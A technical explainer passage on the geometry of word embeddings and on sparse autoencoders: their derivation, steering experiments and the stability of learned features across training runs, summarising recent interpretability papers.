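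The size of each wave depends on how the association fades. For exponential fading, with the year scaled to a length of 2, the wave that repeats n times a year has a size in proportion to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the time over which the association fades. The size falls as n rises, so the slowest waves dominate. If you plot the months in the two strongest dimensions you get a circle, and adding the third bends it into the shape of a saddle or, as the paper has it, a Pringle.

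### Years, states and a language model

Years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are at the two ends of a line. The waves no longer fit a whole number of times, and the calculation has to account for the ends. The strongest pattern rises from one end of the period to the other, and the next one bends in the middle. Together they form an open curve shaped like a horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples to it. The curve from Wikipedia follows this prediction, with kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry.

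A useful consequence is that you can recover a year from its vector with simple linear regression, because a straight line can be built up from waves. The theory predicts that the squared error should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves included. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this by fitting regressions to half of the years from 1900 to 2020. (With as many waves as years in the fit, the regression matches those years almost perfectly but does badly on the other half.)

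The paper also examines the 48 contiguous US states, using a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states. The proof doesn't apply because the states are unevenly spaced, but the strongest patterns should still change gradually across the map. The strongest patterns did so in the word embeddings, in a text-embedding model called EmbeddingGemma, and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters.

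When the team gave Gemma short prompts such as "In the year 1776", its activations for the months also formed a circle, and its activations for years formed a rippled curve. The team compared the predicted and observed shapes mostly by plotting them side by side. It set the theory's few adjustable values from the Wikipedia counts or, for the states, by inspecting the plots, although it reports that the choice had little effect on the states' patterns.

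Some of the patterns in Gemma reflect how it splits text into tokens and have nothing to do with meaning. It splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. For the US states, the strongest pattern mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and the team left it out.

### A circle from words such as "ski"

The circle remains even without any information about which months occur together. The paper describes this test as removing every sentence that contains two months, but the team actually edited the table, setting the cell for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that occur together as often as chance predicts. They then calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months (except May, which they left out) still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their embeddings were close to the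 original associations removed from the table.

The missing information comes from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, the time of year. Each seasonal word has a date at which it is most common, and two words occur together more often when their dates are close. The strength of the yearly wave grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but the months' co-occurrences with each other never occupy more than 144 cells. With enough seasonal words, erasing those cells makes almost no difference. The same argument explains why the gender direction survives without its example pairs.

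The team tested the explanation by building small tables from the 12 months and a few other words, again with the entries between months set to zero. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Adding more seasonal words, up to 100, reduced the error faster than adding random words did.

The effect depends on compression. In an embedding with as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, the dot products can reproduce every cell of the table, including the erased ones, so the months would not form a circle. With fewer dimensions, the embedding has to keep the patterns that many words share, and those patterns fill in the erased cells. Compression may make a learned structure more stable because the structure then doesn't depend on any small set of examples.

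### What pairwise counts leave open

The counts only partly determine the shape of an embedding. Word2vec's training objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Doubling the first number in every word vector and halving it in every context vector would leave the objective unchanged but alter the distances between words. A circle of months would become an ellipse. The months would keep their order and analogies would still form parallelograms, but a word's nearest neighbour could be different. Karkada and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the context vectors start as a rotated copy of the word vectors, which keeps the relation between the two fixed during training. The counts therefore determine relations such as order and parallelograms more firmly than distances, which depend partly on how training begins.

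The main version of the theory also simplifies the table by assuming that it has no negative eigenvalues, although about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues prove a version without this assumption, but it requires calculations over the whole vocabulary. They use the simpler version for their predictions, which get the relative sizes of the waves right but usually not their overall scale.

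A larger gap in the explanation from word-pair counts is that it leaves out context. "May" is both a month and a verb, so its single vector in a word embedding lies off the circle, and the team often had to leave it out. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt is just the name of a month. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer, and the vector for May moves to its place on the circle. Word-pair counts can predict the circle but not this correction, which requires a model that treats each occurrence of a word separately.

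The proofs apply to word embeddings, and Gemma 2 2B is the only large language model in the tests, so there is still little evidence that the same account holds for much larger models. Karkada and colleagues argue that the geometry comes from the text and is therefore largely independent of architecture. How similar different models are is a separate question. The account does not explain the geometry of hierarchical categories, such as animals, mammals and dogs.

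They also don't test whether Gemma uses its circle. They cite other work in which language models use such waves for arithmetic with months, such as finding the month five months after November.

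## Sparse autoencoder features and their descent from older methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds a language model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and the SAE learns these directions without labels. SAEs became a common tool for studying language models in about 2023, but computational linguists had applied the main idea to word embeddings by 2015, describing each embedding with a few dictionary entries. The mathematics is close to that of LDA.

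### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

In parts of a transformer, such as the feed-forward step, each number in the activation passes through a function separately. Researchers call such a unit a neuron. Most neurons don't have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic.

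The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property a direction instead of a neuron. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

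Superposition works only if properties are rare enough that few are present at once. The network reads a property by taking the dot product of the two numbers with that property's direction. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only the first property is present, with a strength of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network can set negative readings to zero and subtract a little from the rest, which leaves only the first property. But if the first and third properties are both present with a strength of 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the second, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62.

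Language seems to meet this condition, since hardly any text is both Korean and an academic citation in English. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists four quantities, each much larger than the one before: the number of properties active at one time, the number of neurons, the total number of properties, and the number of possible combinations of active properties.

Superposition is probably not the only cause, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each always followed by its own token. If the neuron comes on for one context, the model can predict the next token exactly a quarter of the time. The rest of the time three tokens are equally likely, so the perplexity is 3^(3/4), or about 2.3. If the neuron comes on for two contexts, two tokens are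 always equally likely, and the perplexity is 2. Training for prediction therefore favors a neuron that responds to two contexts.

When the team let only one neuron be active at a time, superposition disappeared, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. This ruled out the simplest remedy, training language models without superposition, so the team decided to take apart the activations of an ordinary model after training.

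### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder and loss

Training an SAE takes five steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and save the activation x at one layer for each token.
2. The encoder gives every feature a score, by multiplying x by that feature's learned weights and adding a constant: wᵢ · x + bᵢ.
3. A sparsity rule turns most of the scores into zeros. What remains is each feature's strength, fᵢ.
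4. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.
5. Compare x̂ with x, and adjust all the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss.

In the basic version, the sparsity rule sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone (a function called ReLU). That wouldn't produce many zeros by itself, so the loss includes a penalty on the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty:

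loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Each direction must have length 1, because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first direction with a strength of 3 and the second with a strength of 4, or it could use the third alone with a strength of 5. Both options reconstruct the activation exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the L1 penalty is lower for the single feature.

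The penalty also makes the SAE understate the strength of every active feature. With λ = 1 and a strength of a on the third direction, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 4.5 instead of the true strength of 5.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with TopK, a rule that keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. If the encoder's weights in the example match the decoder's directions, the three scores are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 4). TopK gave a better reconstruction than ReLU for the same number of active features.

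TopK uses the same number of features for every token, regardless of how much information the activation contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. With an average of 32 active features, this reduced the reconstruction error on both language models tested. A third rule, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves any score above it unchanged. According to *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, uses this rule.

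A low loss doesn't guarantee sensible classes. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary, with an entry for every possible activation, could reconstruct each activation perfectly using one feature. Such a dictionary would capture nothing about what activations have in common. Brown clustering has the same weakness, since the mutual information is highest when every word has its own class.

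Large dictionaries also tend to fill up with dead features, which stop responding to anything during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of features could die without preventive measures. With two changes to the training, only 7 percent died in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Its reconstructions still left out a lot. When the team substituted them for the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 percent as much computation.

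### From Arabic script to the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on eight billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and concentrated on an SAE with 4,096 features. One of those features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar. Arabic script appeared only once across the lists of the 20 texts that most activated each neuron.

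To find out whether the model uses this feature, the team set its strength to zero on Arabic text, and the model predicted Arabic tokens less well. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed strength, which pushed the continuation towards Arabic script. The SAE had learned only from activations, with no information about what the model did next, so these results are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

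Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of about one million, four million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million.

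The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team fixed the feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

Other features depend on context in ways that a class of words can't. One, which responds to errors in computer code, was active on division by zero and on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Raising its strength made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

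Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that added. When the researchers raised the feature's strength, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports these tests. The researchers picked the features because they were easy to interpret or interesting, much as the IBM team picked its best Brown clusters in 1992, so the tests show that such features exist but not that most features are like them.

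More recent work often changes what the SAE reconstructs. A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward step from its input, so its features describe what the step does. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features at one layer to predict which features will be active at the next. *SAEScientist-Bench* instead tests whether AI agents can do SAE research on their own.

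### Sparse coding of word embeddings

Nothing in the SAE's loss is specific to language models. If x is a word's embedding instead of an activation, the result is essentially sparse coding, a technique already established in neuroscience and image processing. Sparse coding mainly differs in having no encoder. Instead, a program searches for the best few entries for each vector separately, which is slower but can be more accurate.

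In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used an L1 penalty to turn embeddings of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, more than 90 percent of which were zeros. To test whether the new dimensions made more sense, they asked three people to find the intruder in sets of five words, where the other four scored highly on the same dimension. The participants found the intruder 57 percent of the time with the original dimensions and 71 percent with the sparse ones, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The top words for one original dimension were "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval", while those for one sparse dimension were "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief".

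*Word Equations* (2020) makes the idea easier to picture, because most of its dictionary entries are words. Its sum for "carbon" includes 0.79 nitrogen + 0.30 fossil + 0.13 wood + 0.11 global. It also includes smaller amounts of other words, and several grammatical entries, such as −0.38 for capitalization. The sum for "reefs" is mainly islands, rocks, dredging and oysters, with a very small negative weight on "demon".

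Sparse coding can also be seen as clustering in which a word may belong to several clusters. Berend (2016) made this comparison in *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* and tested sparse coding against Brown clustering, using 1,024 dictionary entries and 1,024 clusters learned from the same Wikipedia articles. Berend used each as input features for a part-of-speech tagger trained on labelled examples. Averaged over 12 languages, accuracy was 94.4 percent with sparse codes, 93.3 percent with Brown clusters, and 91.2 percent with the original embeddings without sparse coding.

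However, the advantage over Brown clustering depended on the embeddings, and those results are for the best of four kinds. With GloVe, another popular kind, the sparse codes reached only 91.9 percent and scored below Brown clusters. Letting a word belong to several classes may help, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the quality of the embeddings.

The clearest case for multiple membership is a word with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the embedding of "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings that its separate senses would have had:

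tie ≈ α₁ tie(clothing) + α₂ tie(drawn match) + α₃ tie(fastening) + …

In their model of how text arises, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. They tested this by pairing unrelated words and replacing both words in each pair with one invented word, which then had two known senses. With ten pairs, the invented words' embeddings had an average cosine of about 0.9 with the weighted sums that the theory predicts. The average was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

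The equation alone doesn't determine the senses, because you can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all the words share a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, with at most five for each word. A direction that is useful for "tie" then has to be useful for "trousers" and "blouse" as well. The directions for "spring" corresponded to the start of a period, parts of a car's suspension, flowers, streams and weather. The program often got the last one or two directions for a word wrong, such as one about opera singers for "tie".

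Arora and colleagues compare these entries to topics and Brown clusters. If each word may use only one entry, with a fixed weight of 1, sparse coding becomes ordinary clustering, which assigns each word to its nearest center. Allowing each word five entries lets the clusters overlap.

SAEs were a short step from this earlier work. *xSense* (2018) had already trained an autoencoder on word embeddings with a limit on active entries, the principle behind TopK, and connected the results to Arora and colleagues' dictionary. Bricken and colleagues later chose autoencoders over more powerful sparse coding methods partly because autoencoders can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a more powerful method might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

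### A topic model that leads to the same loss

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, connect SAEs to LDA more formally. They describe a recipe for generating an embedding of a whole document, which they call a continuous topic model:

1. Draw the document's mixture of topics, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions that will make up the embedding. This corresponds to the number of words in a document.
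3. For each contribution, pick a topic according to the mixture. Then draw a direction close to that topic's main direction, and a strength.
4. Add up all the contributions and some random noise.

This model builds an embedding by adding up vectors, much as LDA builds a document by adding up words. Girrbach and Akata show that the topic strengths that most probably produced a given embedding are the ones that minimize the SAE loss, under three assumptions. The first is that an embedding is the sum of a very large number of very small contributions, with a finite total. The second is that all contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction. The third is that, once the mixture is fixed, the total strength of one topic is independent of the others.

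The second assumption reduces the embedding x to a sum of topic directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the topic's total strength fᵢ, plus noise. This is the SAE's decoder. The rest follows from multiplying probabilities:

1. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the probability of x given the strengths is proportional to e^(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ²).
2. With suitable settings, the sum of the strengths has an exponential distribution, so its probability is proportional to e^(−β Σ fᵢ). All mixtures of topics are equally likely.
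3. The most probable strengths maximize the product of the two, which is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm: ‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + β Σ fᵢ.
4. Multiplying by 2σ² gives ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with λ = 2σ²β.

The L1 penalty thus corresponds to a prior belief that large totals are unlikely. λ increases with the noise in the embeddings, as expected, since noisier data justifies fewer conclusions. For TopK, Girrbach and Akata replace the first assumption with a fixed limit on the number of active topics.

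One step in the derivation is shaky. The first assumption introduces a quantity κ, which controls how the total strength is distributed. Girrbach and Akata need κ to be large to treat the proportions in the embedding as the document's true mixture, but they set it to 1 to obtain the exponential distribution. If κ stayed large, the loss would have an extra term that favors larger totals.

A shorter derivation of the same loss doesn't involve topics. It assumes only that each strength independently follows an exponential distribution. The prior is then proportional to e^(−β Σ fᵢ), and its negative logarithm gives the L1 penalty. The directions could stand for themes, code errors or anything else that combines by addition. The topic derivation shows that an SAE can be understood as a topic model, but the loss doesn't require its features to be topics.

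### Themes or controls

Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes whose activity combines to explain an embedding, rather than directions that can steer a model. They suggest this would explain why attempts to control models with single features have often disappointed.

Their experiments support the first half of this. They trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings of reviews, news and tweets, and merged the features into 50 to 500 topics. They then tested whether a language model could pick out the one word in six that did not belong to a topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 percent of the time for the SAE and 45 percent for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40 and 32 percent. SAEs are evidently good at finding themes in collections of documents.

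But these experiments measured the quality of topics, not the effects of changing a feature. They also used embeddings of whole documents and images. A document embedding summarizes a text, so you would expect to find themes in it, and it is a final output, so no later layers turn it into behavior that could be steered. An activation inside a language model, by contrast, belongs to one token and feeds into the model's later computation.

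The two halves of the conclusion are also separate claims. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has a very clear theme, and changing the feature changed what the model wrote. The addition feature is hard to describe as a theme because it distinguishes between pieces of code that differ by a single symbol.

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is running. Results from 2026 are mixed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning* warns that features trained for reconstruction need not be useful for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended. The texts that activate a feature therefore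 don't reliably predict the effect of steering with it.

Many researchers now steer models with groups of features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a common approach, in which researchers compare how active each feature is on contrasting sets of examples, then combine the relevant ones with suitable weights. This is consistent with Girrbach and Akata's doubts about single features, but not with the broader claim that features can't serve as controls.

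Steering with extreme values is also limited evidence of what a feature normally does. Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces, so the result shows only what the direction can do. Removing a feature at its ordinary strength, as in the Arabic test, is more informative, as is tracing which features contribute to a particular output. When Claude 3 Sonnet had to run code containing an addition function, the addition feature was among the ten that contributed most. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes related work on circuits, which are networks of features that affect one another, and reports that researchers have used circuits to make targeted changes to a model's behavior.

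The results are so uneven because SAE training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct activations, whether or not the language model uses that feature. Only some features will control the model's output, and finding them requires changing features one at a time or in groups and observing the effect.

### The five methods compared

SAE classes can reflect more context than those of the older methods because an SAE works from a language model's activations. The activation at each token can reflect all the preceding text, including its order. A feature can therefore be active on "bar" only where "bar" means addition.

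SAEs also make it possible to experiment on a model by changing a class, because their features describe a separate model that already works. Moving "Friday" to a different Brown cluster would change the predictions of the model built from those clusters, but you would learn nothing about any other system.

As with the older methods, the researcher sets the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the features vary with that size and with the random seed.

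| Method | What it classes | Membership | Context used | Training goal | Who sets the number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown clustering | Word types | Hard | Adjacent words | High mutual information between adjacent classes | The researcher |
| Hidden Markov model | Word occurrences | Graded, as probabilities | The surrounding sequence of words | High probability for the text | The researcher |
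| LDA | Word occurrences and documents | Graded, as proportions | The whole document, without word order | Topics that account well for the text, given the priors | The researcher |
| Word embeddings (word2vec) | Word types | Graded, as positions in a space | Words a few positions away | Telling real word pairs from random ones | Nobody, but the researcher sets the number of dimensions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, usually one per token | Graded, with several features active at once | All the text the language model has processed so far | Accurate reconstruction from few features | The researcher sets a maximum, and some features die |

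## Whether a repeated run finds the same features

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data and language model, with the same settings, can learn mostly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on a feed-forward step of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, and changed only the random seed. Only about 30 percent of each SAE's roughly 131,000 features had a counterpart in the other.

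Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list all the features in a model, so that they could check the list for signs of lying, for example. That plan assumes there is one correct list for an SAE to find. If most of the list changes when you train the SAE again, a feature's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### When two features count as the same

As with LDA topics, the numbering is arbitrary, so you have to pair the features before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose calculated the cosine between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a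 cosine of at least 0.7.

Two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. The cosines also fell into a high group and a low group, which makes a single cut-off reasonable.

On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42 percent of their features. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more. Across the nine runs, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features still appeared in no other run. This share was falling slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it best, so a few more runs would not have found all the features.

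Paulo and Belrose call the features without a counterpart "orphans", and some of them make sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. Features that more runs shared were easier to describe on average, but any single run missed some that made sense. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

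### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

If a feature is missing from the second of two runs, you can't tell whether it rarely reappears or usually does and was missed by chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) therefore trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs.

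About 52 percent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs. About 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5 percent of the runs or fewer. The remaining 38 percent were in between.

The least stable features tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while the most stable more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of the descriptions of stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4 and 32 percent. When they gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of 100 features, it sorted them into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy.

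Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. The team masked features by setting their strengths to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable features are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the team masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the stable features still did far more damage on both measures. However, the team masked features in random batches, so the test can't rule out that a particular unstable feature is important.

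A control experiment repeated the training on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had descriptions that scored well. This shows that the stable features depend on what GPT-2 learned, and that a plausible description does not guarantee that a feature is stable.

### Why 30 percent and 75 percent can both be right

The two averages measure the same thing. If features reappear in 75 percent of other runs on average, then two runs have 75 percent of their features in common on average. But the experiments differed in several ways:

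| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Source of activations | A feed-forward step | The running vector after a layer |
| Features per SAE | About 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Each feature with its nearest match |
| Average share in common | 30% | 75% |

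The pairing method makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches when they switched to one-to-one pairing. But requiring the encoder directions to match as well can greatly reduce the number of matches. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) compared ordinary SAEs on Pythia 70M and found that just under 10 percent of features passed the decoder test, but fewer than 2 percent passed the strict test on both the encoder and decoder directions.

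Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between runs when the dictionary was larger and when more features were active per token. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of sparsity using three runs per setting on Pythia 70M. They called a feature stable if both other runs contained a match for its decoder direction. The share of stable features was 64 percent with 64 active features per token, 56 percent with 128, and 3 percent with 256. Most features in the 256 setting were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 percent were stable.

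Lim and colleagues used the same layer of the same model as Jedryszek and Crook, whose ordinary SAEs scored below 10 percent on the decoder test at every sparsity they tried. But Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, and the training differed in other ways. A stability figure therefore depends on the whole training setup, not just the language model.

The amount of training data is part of that recipe. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that passed the strict test rose from 2 to 17 to 29 percent. Even with less data, the reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features would stay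 the same with more data.

Those percentages may overstate the overlap. Of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, two have the same feature number in both SAEs. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights might have had less in common.

More training data doesn't entirely remove instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features levelled off at about 8 percent. The size of the language model may matter less than the gap between Llama and GPT-2 suggests, because they found 48 to 68 percent of features stable and at most 4 percent unstable on Gemma 2 2B. But neither team applied its rule to the other's SAEs, so the results don't show how much each difference contributes.

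Both teams, like Lim and colleagues, gave every run the same data in the same order. Stability might be lower if the order changed as well.

### The same space with different axes

A feature can fail to reappear even if the next run covers the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses these:

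- a = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)
- b = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)
- c = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These directions are also perpendicular and of length 1, and combinations of them can reach every point in the region. For example, the point (3, 0, 0) is 2a − b + 2c. But the cosine between an old direction and a new one is one of the new direction's coordinates, so it never exceeds 0.67. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the two sets have no features in common.

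Sparsity is supposed to prevent this. If each activation lay along just one of the original axes, rebuilding it would take one feature from the first set but three from the second, including one with a negative strength, which an ordinary SAE doesn't allow. But if the activations fill the region evenly in every direction, neither set has an advantage, and which one the SAE learns depends on its random starting weights.

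Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features arise in this way. When they compared equal numbers of stable and unstable features, the unstable ones filled the equivalent of 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. The space these features spanned, called a subspace, therefore stayed largely the same from run to run, even though the individual directions changed.

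To test whether this mechanism alone could produce instability, they generated artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself far more reliably than chance would predict.

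The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the artificial example. The shared subspace has about 450 of the 768 dimensions, or 59 percent, and even a random subspace of that size would capture, on average, about 59 percent of a random vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

### Predicting stability from a single run

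Training many SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from six statistics calculated from a single run. These were how often a feature is active, how strong it is when active, how much worse the reconstruction gets without it, the length of its encoder weights, its encoder constant, and how crowded it is. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

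They scored the predictor by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Pythia 70M, with 64 active features per token, it scored 0.869. Frequency alone scored 0.610 and crowding alone 0.816. (The task was easier than it might have been, because they left out features that reappeared in one of the other two runs but not both.)

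The predictor also worked on other models without retraining. The last column gives the score of a predictor fitted to the new model's own features:

| Tested on | Predictor from Pythia 70M | Predictor fitted to that model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.823 |

Before computing these scores, Lim and colleagues rescaled each statistic to the new model's own average and spread, which doesn't require knowing which features are stable. Rescaling made little difference within the Pythia family, but without it the score on GPT-2 was 0.414, worse than guessing. One statistic, the effect on reconstruction, varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia 70M and outweighed the other five.

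The predictor also transferred poorly between stages of training, scoring only about 0.70 when fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens and applied to SAEs trained on a billion. The largest model tested has 410 million parameters, so the predictor's usefulness for much larger models is unknown.

Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that a crowded region leaves more freedom to rotate the axes. A crowded region might only offer more chances to match the wrong feature above 0.7, so they checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens. They were, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

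The matches are therefore real, which counts against the idea that a stable feature is just whichever direction happens to be nearby in a shared subspace. But the check covered only features that reappeared, so Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation could still be right about the ones that didn't.

### Removing a feature and its counterpart

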